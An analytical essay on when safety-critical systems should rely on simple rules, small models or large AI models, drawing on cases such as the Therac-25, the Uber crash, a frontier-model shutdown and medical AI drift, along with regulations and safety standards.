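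The same priorities leave gaps in the protection. Auto GCAS does not act during landing or refuelling, at very low speeds, or when a subsystem it needs has failed, and the pilot can switch it off. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) describes a newer approach for a research F-16 that runs continuously and changes the pilot's command to the closest safe one, so a small correction can replace a sudden takeover.

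Carmakers have started to sell a similar arrangement. NVIDIA, which supplies the driving software for the new Mercedes-Benz CLA, says a single learned system does the core driving while a conventional safety system runs in parallel. It describes the new S-Class similarly. Both descriptions come from the supplier. To judge the benefit, outsiders would need to know how often the conventional system intervenes, how often it is right, and which crashes it fails to prevent.

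### Two machines that lost their guards

The Therac-25 was a computer-controlled radiotherapy machine that the Canadian company AECL sold in the 1980s. It could treat patients directly with a weak electron beam, or aim a much stronger beam at a metal target to produce X-rays. The strong beam could kill a patient if the target was not in place. The previous model, the Therac-20, had hardware interlocks to prevent this, but AECL left them out of the new machine and relied on software.

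Between 1985 and 1987, the Therac-25 radiation therapy machine gave six patients massive overdoses, and at least three of them died as a result. In two cases in Texas, the operator had corrected a typing mistake so quickly that the software set the beam for one kind of treatment and the rest of the machine for the other. A safety analysis by AECL, the manufacturer, had put the chance of the computer selecting the wrong mode at four in a billion. The Therac-20's software had the same fault, but that machine's hardware interlocks had kept it from hurting anyone.

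The Therac-25 case shows how a simple guard can hide a fault in a complex component for years, so that the guard then looks unnecessary. The machine's software was hand-written, so the case is not evidence against learned components.

In March 2018 an Uber test vehicle killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The NTSB found that the car's sensors had first detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. The software classified her in turn as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle. Each time it changed the classification, it discarded her earlier positions, so it never predicted that she would cross the car's path. At about 44 miles an hour, a car with the brakes in the example above needs just under two seconds' warning to stop.

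The car was a Volvo with its own emergency braking, which Uber disabled whenever the self-driving software was in control, partly because the two companies' radars could interfere with each other. Uber had also programmed its software to hold back hard braking for one second after detecting an emergency, because it was concerned about false alarms. The person in the driver's seat was supposed to step in but was looking at a phone. In Volvo's simulations of the crash, its braking system avoided hitting Herzberg in 17 of 20 variations and slowed the car to below 10 miles an hour in the other three.

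Bansal and colleagues include the crash in their 2022 survey of fatal accidents in which the software missed or ignored an obstacle. Their detector does not classify objects, so changing labels could not have disrupted it in this way. However, Herzberg was moving across the road, so their guarantee does not cover the case.

### Safe AI and safe use of AI

*Safe AI vs Safe use of AI* (Winther and Fredriksen, 2025) argues that researchers put too much effort into making AI itself safe. People usually want AI in a plant or vehicle because it performs better, and a conventional component can often handle safety. If the AI then behaves strangely, the safety function stops the plant. Such stops are a reliability problem, and showing that a system is reliable takes much less rigorous evidence than showing that it is safe.

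The case for a simple guard is strongest in a plant that already has an independent safety system. In the boiler room, a neural network could control the burner to save fuel while the old piston still shut the fuel valve at the set pressure. A monitor could switch the burner back to the old controller before the pressure got that high, which would avoid needless shutdowns. The engineers would have to show only that the new parts cannot interfere with the piston, and the network could even keep learning during operation.

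Without an independent safety system, the monitor and the old controller have to keep the process safe. Engineers then need to show that the monitor will detect trouble and switch in time, that the old controller can recover from the states in which it takes over, and that neither the network nor the monitor can make the old controller fail. Winther and Fredriksen think this is often feasible if the process changes slowly enough.

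The argument is convincing for boilers but less so for cars. The proposal is that a car could follow a cable buried in the road to stay in its lane, and use lidar or radar with simple rules to avoid collisions. Hardly any roads have such a cable, so the guard in *Synergistic Simplex* relied on learned lane detection. The geometric detector is closer to this proposal, but its guarantee does not cover moving traffic.

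A needless intervention can also be dangerous. Suppose the learned driver makes an error that would cause a crash once in 100,000 kilometres, and the guard brakes hard for no reason once in 1,000 kilometres. The guard then makes 100 needless stops for every crash it prevents. If one in 200 of those stops leads to a rear-end collision, the guard causes half as many crashes as it prevents. It is still worth having, but passengers will notice the needless stops more than the prevented crashes, and somebody may switch it off, as the F-16 pilot predicted.

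A guard also cannot respond to a hazard it cannot detect. A pressure switch covers nearly every way a burner controller could burst a boiler, because they all raise the pressure. On a street, no single measurement covers every hazard. A lidar detector does not detect that the light is red or that a police officer is waving the car back, and the earlier reliability figures showed how quickly missed failures erase the benefit of a backup. Adding a guard for each hazard brings back the long lists of exceptions that made hand-written rules fail.

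Some systems have no safe state. A ventilator cannot stop while a patient depends on it, so its fallback has to keep the patient breathing, perhaps at a fixed rate that a doctor set beforehand. A model that reads heart traces is even harder to guard. Sending everyone to the catheter laboratory would harm healthy people and overwhelm the staff, while sending no one would leave patients with blocked arteries to die. A guard would have to recognise the blockages that the model misses, but the simple rule available, the ST threshold, misses many of them too.

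## Who can keep the system working, and what happens if the supplier withdraws?

A guard protects a plant only while somebody maintains it, and the learned component it monitors needs maintenance too. The handpump record suggested that who does the repairs often matters as much as the machine. Software repairs may fall to a technician on site, a hospital's own analyst, or a company on another continent whose government can order it to stop.

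### What each kind of component needs

The boiler alarm needs different things depending on how the plant builds it.

| Component | Hardware to keep in stock | Data | Skills | Network link or licence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Piston interlock | Springs and seals | None | Fitter | Neither |
| Threshold | Sensor and circuit | A reference gauge to check against | Instrument technician | Neither |
| Long rule set | Sensors, ordinary computer | A record of every change to the plant | Someone who knows the rules | Usually neither |
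| Small learned model | Sensors, ordinary computer | Marked local records for refitting | Analyst, now and then | Licence if proprietary |
| Large model on site | Graphics processor | Marked local test cases | Machine-learning engineer | Licence |
| Large model run by a supplier | Ordinary computer | Marked local test cases, rerun when the supplier changes the model | Supplier's staff, plus a local tester | Both |

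All six also need monitoring. The model that a supplier runs over the internet needs little equipment on site, which makes it attractive to a small plant, but more people outside the plant can interrupt it.

### A new sensor at one site

Suppose the plant replaces its pressure sensor and the new one reads half a bar low. The threshold alarm, set at 10 bar, now sounds at a true pressure of 10.5 bar, and the two-parameter logistic regression from earlier sounds at 9.4 bar instead of 8.9. A technician with a reference gauge can correct either by changing one number.

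A threshold can still fail silently. If the new sensor reports in megapascals (1 MPa is 10 bar), an alarm set to "10" won't sound until the pressure reaches 100 bar. Checking the sensor against the same reference gauge would reveal the mistake in minutes.

A deep network that monitors the boiler's sound is harder to check after the plant changes the microphone. The new microphone may alter safe and dangerous sounds by different amounts, so a single correction may not fix the network. To test whether it does, the plant would need recordings of dangerous episodes made with the new microphone, and it should have hardly any.

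*AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices* (Blum, Morant and colleagues, 2026) tested one commercial AI system on 22,673 mammograms from Swiss breast screening, taken on three makes of machine. The system scores each mammogram from 0 to 100, and the best single threshold for all three makes together was 23.

| Machine | Median score | Flagged at 23 | Cancers caught at 23 | Machine's own best threshold | Cancers caught at that threshold |
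|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Siemens | 10 | 23.5% | 67 of 74 | 37 | 65 of 74 |
| GE | 8 | 22.7% | 19 of 21 | 30 | 19 of 21 |
| Philips | 3 | 5.0% | 23 of 35 | 16 | 27 of 35 |

At the general threshold, the AI system missed 12 of the 35 cancers on the Philips machine. The radiologists caught 33 of the 35, so most of the images contained enough information to detect the cancer. A likely explanation is that the system's training images came mostly from Siemens, GE and Hologic machines, as an executive of the AI company told the researchers. Lowering the threshold for the Philips machine recovered only four of the missed cancers. With only 35 cancers, the system's true detection rate on that machine at the general threshold could be anywhere from 48 to 81 percent.

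One of the six sites changed its machine during the study. If a site moved from Siemens to Philips without telling the people who look after the AI, the system would flag 5 women in 100 instead of 23 or 24. Someone counting flags would notice within days, though busy staff might take the drop as good news. Someone counting missed cancers would take far longer to notice, because a site that screens 2,000 women a year has about 11 cancers, of which the system would miss about one before the change and about four after it.

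In London the error went the other way. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, ran Google's system at 12 screening sites without letting it affect patients' care, using thresholds set on mammograms from 2016. The AI would have recalled 11.3 percent of women in one screening service and 12.3 percent in the other, compared with 3.8 and 5.3 percent for the first human reader. After about two weeks the team reset the thresholds, and the AI's rates fell to 6.7 and 10 percent. The AI still ranked women by risk as well as before, so the thresholds caused most of the problem. The researchers warn that drift is hard to detect in this kind of screening because recall rates varied so much from week to week.

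### How XCON's rules multiplied

Hand-written rules can decay just as badly. XCON was a rule-based program that the Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) used to check orders for its VAX computers. Customers chose from a long list of components, and some orders included incompatible parts or left out essential ones. XCON completed each order and worked out where each part should go in the cabinet.

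Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University wrote the first version of XCON, which DEC received in 1980 with about 750 rules. *R1 And Beyond*, a 1984 account by the DEC engineer Polit, describes the handover. Most of the engineers assigned to maintain XCON were not experts in AI, and none knew the programming language. They needed about a year and a lot of help from the university to take it over, by which time it had about 1,000 rules. When Polit wrote, it had 2,500. It later reached 6,200, and about half of them changed every year, or roughly 12 every working day. DEC eventually designed a new language to make XCON's successor easier to maintain.

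XCON was still a success. Middlesex University's *Configuration with R1/XCon (1978)* reports that by 1986 it had processed 80,000 orders with 95 to 98 percent accuracy, and that it saved DEC an estimated $25 million a year. But to keep such systems going, DEC had to set up a training programme that a village or a small clinic could not run, with a 14-week course followed by a nine-month apprenticeship.

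The rules multiplied because DEC kept launching new components. New components would also have been a problem for a learned system, because past orders don't include them, but an engineer can write a rule for a new part the day it goes on sale. A boiler may go ten years without a comparable change, so its rules should need much less work.

Hospitals have the same trouble with rules on a smaller scale. *Clinical decision support malfunctions related to medication routes* (Wright, Nelson and colleagues, 2022) describes nine cases in which drug alerts appeared when they should not have, or failed to appear. The rules relied on lists of the ways a patient can take a drug, and a rule could be readable even when its list was wrong. A common mistake was to include routes by which the drug does not reach the rest of the body, as with some skin creams.

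### Eighteen days without Fable 5

Late on Friday 12 June 2026, Anthropic switched off its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Kahn (2026) reported that the US Commerce Department had used export controls to bar the company from giving any foreign national access. According to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026), the order covered foreigners inside the United States as well as abroad, and Anthropic cut off all its customers, including Americans, to make sure it complied.

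Some "trusted" American organisations got Mythos 5 back two weeks later, according to *US Lifts Export Ban on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable* (Outlook Business, 2026). Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that Anthropic had restored Fable 5 worldwide by 1 July.

A component that is interrupted for about 18 days is available for at most 95 percent of the year. A boiler alarm that depended on Fable 5 would have missed about one overpressure in twenty. Both models were new, so probably few hospitals or plants had built safety functions on them yet.

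A contract with a second supplier would have only partly solved the problem, because two American suppliers are subject to the same government, much as two protection channels in a reactor may share a sensor. On 26 June, OpenAI confirmed that under government pressure it would at first release GPT-5.6 only to a limited number of vetted organisations, according to Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026). A better backup would have been an older model that the order did not cover, provided the customer had already tested it on the same task.

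Customers also could not have foreseen the order. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the decision arbitrary and says Amazon's report of a jailbreak, a way around the model's safeguards, apparently prompted it. The administration has since drawn up a framework for new frontier models. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that the framework is voluntary in name only. The government, it notes, declined to publish the framework, so a hospital can hardly plan around its conditions.

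A computer kept on site still depends on its supplier if the supplier can change it remotely. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers around the world, most of which had nothing else wrong with them, and hospitals had to postpone operations.

### Waymo in the San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025 a power cut in San Francisco put out traffic lights across much of the city, and Waymo's driverless cars stopped and blocked traffic. The cars had a simple rule to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop. According to Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals successfully that day. But the cars would sometimes request confirmation from a remote helper that it was safe to go, and the blackout caused so many requests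 at once that the replies were slow.

A small shortage of helpers can cause a long queue. Suppose ten helpers each take 30 seconds per request, so they answer 20 a minute. If requests rise to 25 a minute, the queue grows by five cars a minute. After 20 minutes, 100 cars are waiting, and the next car to ask will wait five minutes in the middle of a junction. Stanford CIS, a law and technology centre, points out that delays can grow beyond what the shortage alone would cause, because stranded robotaxis block others.

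Self-driving safety researcher Philip Koopman told Fortune (2025) that Waymo's trouble during the blackout was an "operational management failure" and did not look like a software failure in the cars. He said Waymo should have suspended the service as soon as its cars had trouble. *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (Axios, 2025) reports that the blackout also took down mobile phone networks, which raises the possibility that hundreds of cars could lose all contact with their remote helpers in an earthquake.

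A human check probably makes a doubtful crossing safer on an ordinary day, but in the blackout it became a common cause of failure for thousands of crossings. Smart Cities Dive (2025) reports that Waymo responded with better emergency procedures and an update to let the cars cross dark junctions "more decisively". The update should make the cars less dependent on human helpers, but people will check fewer doubtful crossings. Waymo would need to show that the cars' own decisions are good enough without that check.

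### When the fallback is a doctor

If an AI system fails in a hospital, the usual fallback is a doctor who did the job before the system arrived and may now be out of practice.

The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to check the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced AI to mark suspicious growths on the screen. The date determined whether the AI was on, so the same doctors kept doing some examinations without it. The share of unaided examinations in which they found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4 percent (226 of 795) in the three months before the AI arrived to 22.4 percent (145 of 648) in the three months after. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000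 colonoscopies and averaged 27.6 years of experience.

The patients after the change were slightly younger, but adjusting for age and sex did not remove the drop. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggested in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) that rushing or tiredness might instead explain the drop, because the total number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382. He also doubted that someone with 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months. Advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, were about as common in both periods, at roughly 6 per 100 examinations, so most of the missed growths may have been minor.

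The October 2026 review *Augmentation or erosion?* identified this as the only direct evidence that clinicians lose skill after using AI. A Norwegian trial published in June 2026, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues), found no such loss. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. The table shows how often they found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

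| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

After adjustment for differences between patients, the inexperienced doctors ended about where they had started. The trial does not rule out a real fall to about 23 percent among the experienced doctors, which would be nearly as large a loss as the Polish one.

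Pedersen and colleagues suggest that both results may be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped, so the effect may fade once doctors work without AI again. That would be reassuring over a doctor's career but less so in an outage, because the doctors will have been using the system until it failed, which is closer to the Polish situation.

Skill loss does not by itself make the AI a bad choice. If doctors find adenomas in a share A of patients with AI, B without ever having used it, and F when the AI is suddenly missing, patients do worse on average only if the AI is unavailable for more than this share of the time:

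$$u = \frac{A - B}{A - F}$$

Budzyń and colleagues cite a combined analysis of 20 randomised trials in which AI raised detection by 8.1 percentage points. That would lift the Polish doctors' original detection rate from 28.4 percent to 36.5 percent while the AI is working. Since their unaided rate fell to 22.4 percent after they had used AI, it would have to be unavailable 57 percent of the time to cancel out the benefit. But the Polish team points out that the unaided doctors in those trials may also have lost some skill. If they had lost as much as the Polish doctors, the rate with AI would be only 30.5 percent, and the limit would fall to 26 percent. Many studies of everyday practice have found no benefit from AI at all. In that case, any outage leaves patients worse off than if the hospital had never bought the system.

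van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter with the same title as the Polish paper, argue that doctors may be moving their attention to other parts of the job, which is harmless as long as the hospital preserves the skills it needs when automation fails. They recommend measuring doctors' performance with and without AI separately, and scheduling regular periods with the AI switched off. This seems sensible, and cheap compared with finding out during an outage. There is also some evidence that AI can help people learn. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, report better later colonoscopies from trainees who had learned with AI, though they assessed only six doctors.

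### Complex models on local hardware

Simplicity and local control are separate choices. The colonoscopy detectors are deep networks, but they run on a processor beside the patient and need no internet connection to mark a polyp. Epic's first sepsis model was simple, but the hospitals using it did not control it.

Language models can run locally too if their developers release the weights, the file of numbers that training produced. The memory needed is roughly the number of parameters times the space each one takes. With parameters compressed to half a byte each, which is common, a model with 14 billion parameters needs about 7 gigabytes and fits on a good laptop. Models of about that size did well on some outcomes in the earlier test on Stanford patient records. A model with a trillion parameters would need about 500 gigabytes, which means a server with several expensive graphics processors.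 Compression can change a model's answers, so engineers should test the compressed version.

A supplier cannot withdraw or change a copy of an open model that a hospital has already downloaded. The American framework for frontier models excludes open models, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), but this has shifted attention to security concerns about Chinese ones such as Kimi K3 and Qwen. A government could still forbid hospitals to use them, so a hospital that relies on one should have a tested alternative.

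The hospital also takes on the repairs. If its only graphics processor fails once every three years and a replacement takes two weeks to arrive, the model is available about 98.7 percent of the time. If the hospital keeps a spare and has someone who can fit it within a day, availability rises to 99.9 percent. The calculation is the same as for the village pumps.

Development agencies and companies promote cheap models of this kind as "small AI" or "frugal AI", meaning AI that can run on an ordinary phone or with little electricity and data. These programmes are close to Schumacher's idea, but they could repeat the handpump projects' mistakes. Counting downloads or devices delivered, like counting boreholes drilled, doesn't measure whether they keep working. A more useful figure would be the share of devices still giving accurate answers two years after the project's staff have left.

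Local staff are also less able to spot some faults. The screening site with 11 cancers a year could not easily tell a machine that misses about one cancer a year from one that misses about four. A specialist team looking after 20 such sites with the same new machine would see about 75 missed cancers in a year when it expected about 21, which is too many to be chance. The London team could reset its thresholds after two weeks because people with the right skills were watching the recall rates. A clinic with a simple threshold that nobody has calibrated since installation may well be less safe than one with a complicated model and an attentive supplier.

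A hospital can run a fixed copy of the model on its own hardware and send scores and outcomes to remote specialists, who recommend new thresholds and test any update before local staff install it. If the link fails or the supplier withdraws, the model keeps running and the hospital loses only the monitoring. It then has some time to find a replacement before drift becomes dangerous, unless someone changes the imaging machine.

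## What do regulators and safety standards require?

Regulators and standards bodies in Europe and North America seldom require designers to choose the simplest component that works. Some advise designers to consider it first, and others make it easier to approve. Safety standards mostly set the same target for a function however engineers build it, so a simple hand-written rule must meet the same target as a learned component. Under European AI law, however, extra duties depend on whether a component counts as AI.

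### Advice for plants and utilities

The clearest official version of the simplest-adequate principle is in *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), written by the US cybersecurity agency CISA, its Australian counterpart and seven other agencies. Operational technology means the computers that monitor and control physical equipment such as pumps, valves and generators. The agencies advise operators to consider whether an established capability meets their needs before pursuing a more complex and novel one. Operators should also ask whether they can maintain an AI system.

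The agencies use the Purdue model, a common way of dividing industrial systems into layers, to show where AI might be useful.

| Layer | What it contains | Examples of AI use |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Sensors and moving parts | Supplying data for training models |
| 1 | Local controllers | Small pre-trained models that detect anomalies or help maintain a safe state |
| 2 | Control systems for one process | Spotting early signs of equipment trouble |
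| 3 | Systems for the whole site | Predicting maintenance needs, advising operators |
| 4 and 5 | Business networks | Language models and agents for office work, analysis of plant data |

CISA and its partners write that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions", because they can invent plausible but false information. The agencies do accept some learned models near the equipment. For example, the boiler's two-parameter regression could run in a local controller at layer 1, while a language model summarised the maintenance notes in the office.

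The agencies advise operators who adopt AI to keep a way to return to traditional automation or manual control, and to decide beforehand how badly the AI must perform before they switch. They also suggest asking suppliers whether a product can work without a constant internet connection, and warn that foreign suppliers may have to obey their own governments. They published this warning six months before the Fable 5 shutdown.

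The agencies' worked example applies their advice on choosing only weakly. In it, a fictional operator wants to predict generator failures 30 days ahead, cut downtime by 25 percent and maintenance costs by 15 percent. But the operator's stated goal is already an "AI-powered" solution, and the example never compares it with a fixed service schedule or a simple vibration alarm. The operator could meet every target without learning whether a cheaper option would have met them too.

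A better recommendation in the guidance is for operators to compare false alarms with true ones. Suppose a company has 200 generators and two fail in a typical month. A model that catches 90 percent of failures and wrongly flags 5 percent of healthy generators will flag about 12 a month, about ten of them healthy. The company could run the vibration alarm on the same records to see whether the model is worth having.

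All of this is voluntary, and the document does not override existing legal duties. The AI Risk Management Framework, which the US standards agency NIST published in 2023, is also voluntary. It asks organisations to take viable non-AI alternatives into account in its part on managing risks, which comes after the parts on identifying and measuring them. An organisation that works through the framework in order may therefore have spent a good deal on its AI system before it considers a non-AI alternative.

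### One safety target for rules and networks

IEC 61508 is the general international standard for electrical and electronic safety systems, and many industries base their own standards on it. It uses the safety integrity levels introduced earlier. For a protective function that acts only occasionally, level 1 requires a probability of failure on demand below 1 in 10, and each higher level divides the limit by ten, so level 4 requires less than 1 in 10,000. Engineers set the level based on the hazard, before they choose the technology. A boiler's protective function therefore has to reach the same level whether it uses a hand-written threshold or a neural network.

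BSI's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* includes the draft scope of the standard's third edition, which permits exemptions from some requirements for low-complexity systems. Roughly, a system is low-complexity if its parts fail in known ways and engineers can work out completely how it behaves after a fault. A limit switch that cuts the power through a relay could qualify, but a set of rules with 30 interacting conditions probably would not, even if people wrote every condition.

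The current edition of IEC 61508, from 2010, has little to offer anyone who wants to use AI. One line of a table covers "artificial intelligence – fault correction", a software architecture technique, and it was not written with today's neural networks in mind. Analog Devices' *Functional Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, a chipmaker's blog post, probably reads too much into that line when it summarises the standard's position on AI as neutral at safety integrity level 1 and "not recommended" above that. A designer can still use a "not recommended" technique after justifying it to the assessor.

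### AI inside, outside and before the safety function

ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2024), a technical report known as TR 5469, deals with AI and functional safety more fully. It covers three arrangements, and the boiler can illustrate each:

- AI inside the safety function, such as a network that decides when to sound the alarm.
- Non-AI protection around equipment that AI controls, such as the piston that shuts the fuel valve if a network mismanages the burner.
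- AI used in design, such as a language model that writes the alarm's program before engineers check and install it.

The report also sorts AI technology into three classes by how well engineers can show that it is safe. The identical Indian edition, the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), puts technology in Class I if existing safety standards are sufficient, in Class II if engineers also need other methods, and in Class III if no known methods reduce the risk enough. A simple linear formula whose parameters an engineer set by hand can usually go in Class I. The boiler's learned regression might go there too if engineers can review and justify both numbers, but a deep network is more likely to be in Class II or III.

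A Class III model may still run in the same plant if engineers isolate it so that it cannot affect the safety function. This is hard because the model can increase how often the safety function is needed, even if it doesn't interfere with it. Suppose a network controls the burner and causes 20 overpressures a year instead of two. If the piston still fails once in 1,000 demands, engineers should expect an unstopped overpressure every 50 years instead of every 500.

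TR 5469 classifies a change in how often the safety system has to act as an indirect effect on safety. In its example classification, models with an indirect effect must finish learning before they go into service. Winther and Fredriksen's proposal to let the burner's network keep learning would fit only if engineers could show that the learning does not affect the safety function.

The report is informative and sets no requirements. It also doesn't solve the main technical problem, which is how to verify machine-learning subsystems for safety-critical use. *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems* (Ladkin, 2024) calls this an open question.

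Its successor, TS 22440, will contain requirements but is unfinished. DIN's German catalogue entry, *Artificial intelligence*, lists the part with the requirements as a project. ISO/IEC's catalogue entry, also titled *Artificial intelligence*, lists the part with worked examples as a committee draft whose comment period closed on 11 April 2026.

The delay matters because the draft third edition of IEC 61508 relies on TS 22440. BSI's draft text applies the standard directly to Class I software, but to Class II software only in combination with TS 22440. IEC closed voting on the third edition on 13 November 2026 and still lists it as in development. If the final version keeps this wording and is published before TS 22440, engineers with a Class II component will have to wait for TS 22440 or negotiate the missing requirements with their assessor.

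### Trains, aircraft and reactors

Railway engineers remain sceptical of learned components. iTeh Standards' *Railway Applications* contains an April 2026 draft amendment to EN 50716, the European standard for railway software, which clarifies its provisions on AI without relaxing them. The drafters list four problems that they are not confident anyone can solve with existing techniques or those in development:

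- making the training data complete and accurate enough;
- verifying the trained software when nobody can analyse its structure;
- confirming that it has learned the right function;
- coping with adversarial attacks and with models that learn correlations instead of causes.

They are more open to AI as a tool for writing tests or documents. For cloud-based tools, they recommend recording the model version and considering a local copy, so that engineers can reproduce their results if the supplier discontinues the tool.

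Aviation regulators are working out how to approve learned components. The FAA's 2024 roadmap on AI safety separates "learned" systems, which are fixed before they fly, from "learning" systems, which change in service, and favours starting with lower-risk uses. In November 2025 the EU's aviation safety agency, EASA, published its first regulatory proposal on AI, which concentrates on systems that assist people or work alongside them. Neither agency requires applicants to prove that a simpler component would fail. The designers of a drone's collision-avoidance network would have to show that the network is safe, but not that they had first tried exact compression of the lookup table it replaces.

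Laws rarely demand the older, hand-written option, but in 2023 Europe still required TCAS II and so ruled out ACAS Xa. The law named the equipment that regulators had already approved, and was not based on a judgement that rules are better than computed tables. Such a mandate can keep an airline from buying a safer system.

Nuclear regulators come closest to a general preference for simplicity. Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation tells its inspectors to expect safety systems that avoid complexity, fail safely and reveal their own faults. The hard-wired secondary system at Sizewell B fits this description, although the plant also needed evidence that the system worked. In September 2024 the British, Canadian and American nuclear regulators published joint principles on AI that take into account both how much autonomy a system has and how serious its failure would be. A program that sorts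 maintenance notes should therefore need much less evidence than one that operates a coolant pump.

### When European law treats a component as AI

The EU's AI Act of 2024 defines an AI system partly by its ability to infer from its inputs how to produce outputs. The preamble excludes systems that only carry out operations automatically using rules defined solely by people. A system that only applies a 10-bar pressure threshold set by an engineer is therefore outside the Act.

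The EU AI Act as adopted classes an AI system as high-risk if a boiler maker uses it as a safety component and the boiler already needs an outside assessment under pressure-equipment law. The maker then has duties on risk management, data quality, record-keeping, human oversight, accuracy and robustness.

The boundary is hard to apply to small models. The 8.9-bar alarm is the same device whether its threshold came from judgement or from a logistic regression, but a company that used the regression has to consider whether it is selling AI. The European Commission's non-binding guidelines of February 2025 exclude some uses of logistic regression from the definition but include some expert systems, so writing rules by hand does not always avoid the Act.

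Under the original EU AI Act, duties for high-risk AI were to start in August 2026 for listed uses such as critical infrastructure, and in August 2027 for safety components in regulated products. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest. The deadlines that apply to manufacturers are in the current consolidated text, and older summaries may be out of date.

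The EU's Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027, requires an independent body to assess safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches". The maker of a conventional safety controller can usually assess it in-house by following the relevant European standards. The regulation does not make clear whether a network that stops learning before sale counts as self-evolving, an ambiguity that affects a great many products.

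### Safer designs or a different label

The instruments differ in how far they favour the simpler option and in whether they check that it works.

| Instrument | Legal force | The simpler option | Evidence that it performs adequately |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint guidance on operational technology | Voluntary | Recommends considering it first | It should meet the operator's needs, but no comparison is set out |
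| NIST framework | Voluntary | Recommends taking it into account | No specific test |
| IEC 61508 | Voluntary unless a law or contract adopts it | Permits it, with exemptions for low complexity | Yes, to the same safety level |
| TR 5469 | Information only | Permits it | Yes, to the same safety level |
| EN 50716 | Voluntary unless a law or contract adopts it | Permits it, and discourages AI in safety functions | Yes, to the required safety level |
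| FAA and EASA documents on AI | Roadmap and proposal | Permit it | Yes, under existing aircraft rules |
| British nuclear principles | Guidance for inspectors | Recommend avoiding complexity | Yes, as part of the plant's safety case |
| AI Act | Law | Permits it, with fewer duties outside the definition | Not under this Act, though product law may ask for it |
| Machinery Regulation | Law | Permits it, often without outside assessment | Yes, under the general safety requirements |

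The European approach is defensible. Nobody can inspect a large network as thoroughly as they can inspect a threshold, so it makes sense for an independent body to examine the network. A manufacturer who switches to a threshold to avoid the expense of that examination may end up with a safer product that is easier to repair. Without AI, the product must still meet the general requirements of safety law.

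Whether the AI Act counts a component as AI depends on how the component got its behaviour, which is only loosely related to how dangerous it is or how hard it is to check. MCAS followed rules that people wrote, so the Act's definition would not cover it. A company could also copy a neural network's behaviour into thousands of hand-edited rules and argue that the result is no longer AI, even though engineers might find those rules harder to understand than a small model the company could have used instead.

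The extra assessment can also discourage a safer design. Suppose workers reach into a manufacturer's presses 2,000 times a year at dangerous moments. A conventional sensor that misses one in 1,000 of these would allow about two injuries a year. A learned sensor that misses one in 5,000 would allow about one every two and a half years. If the cost of outside assessment leads the manufacturer to choose the conventional sensor, more workers will be injured, even though both sensors may meet the legal minimum.

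IEC 61508's exemption for low-complexity systems is better targeted. It depends on whether engineers can work out what a system will do when something breaks, so a company cannot qualify just by changing who wrote the rules. That predictability is a large part of why simple components are safer.

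## How should a designer choose between a rule, a small model and a large one?

Safety standards usually set a target and let engineers choose among the designs that meet it. Under the simplest-adequate principle, they should choose the simplest of these, so the choice depends mostly on what counts as adequate. The options can range from almost any design under a loose target to a single design under a strict one.

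### Two decision rules

Let H(d) be the expected harm from a design d, such as deaths per year, and let C(d) be its complexity. A designer who follows the simplest-adequate principle sets a limit L on harm and looks for

$$\min_d C(d) \quad \text{subject to} \quad H(d) \le L$$

This is the limit rule. The least-harm rule ignores complexity and looks for

$$\min_d H(d)$$

The limit rule and the least-harm rule disagree whenever a more complex design does less harm than the simplest one that meets the limit. Under the limit rule, reducing harm below L doesn't count in a design's favour. A hospital that followed the least-harm rule would spend any amount to prevent one more death, because harm is that rule's only criterion. Tightening L brings the two rules' choices closer together. If L equals the lowest harm any design can achieve, the rules differ only in that the limit rule breaks ties in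 favour of simplicity.

### An invented patient alarm

All the figures in this example are invented. A group of hospitals treats 100,000 patients a year, of whom 1,000 deteriorate dangerously. To detect them, it can use a points score written by doctors, a small model on its own computers, or a large model that a supplier runs remotely. When working, all three raise false alarms at the same rate.

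If a component catches a share c of cases while working and is available for a share a of the time, it misses 1,000 × (1 − ca) of the 1,000 cases. The hospitals could also use the large model and switch to the points score during outages. The share of cases caught is then

$$0.90 \times 0.85 + 0.10 \times 0.995 \times 0.70 \approx 0.835$$

| Design | Catches while working | Available | Missed per 1,000 cases |
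|---|---|---|---|
| Points score | 70% | 99.5% | 304 |
| Small model | 78% | 99% | 228 |
| Large model | 85% | 90% | 235 |
| Large model with the score as fallback | 85%, or 70% in outages | 99.95% | 165 |

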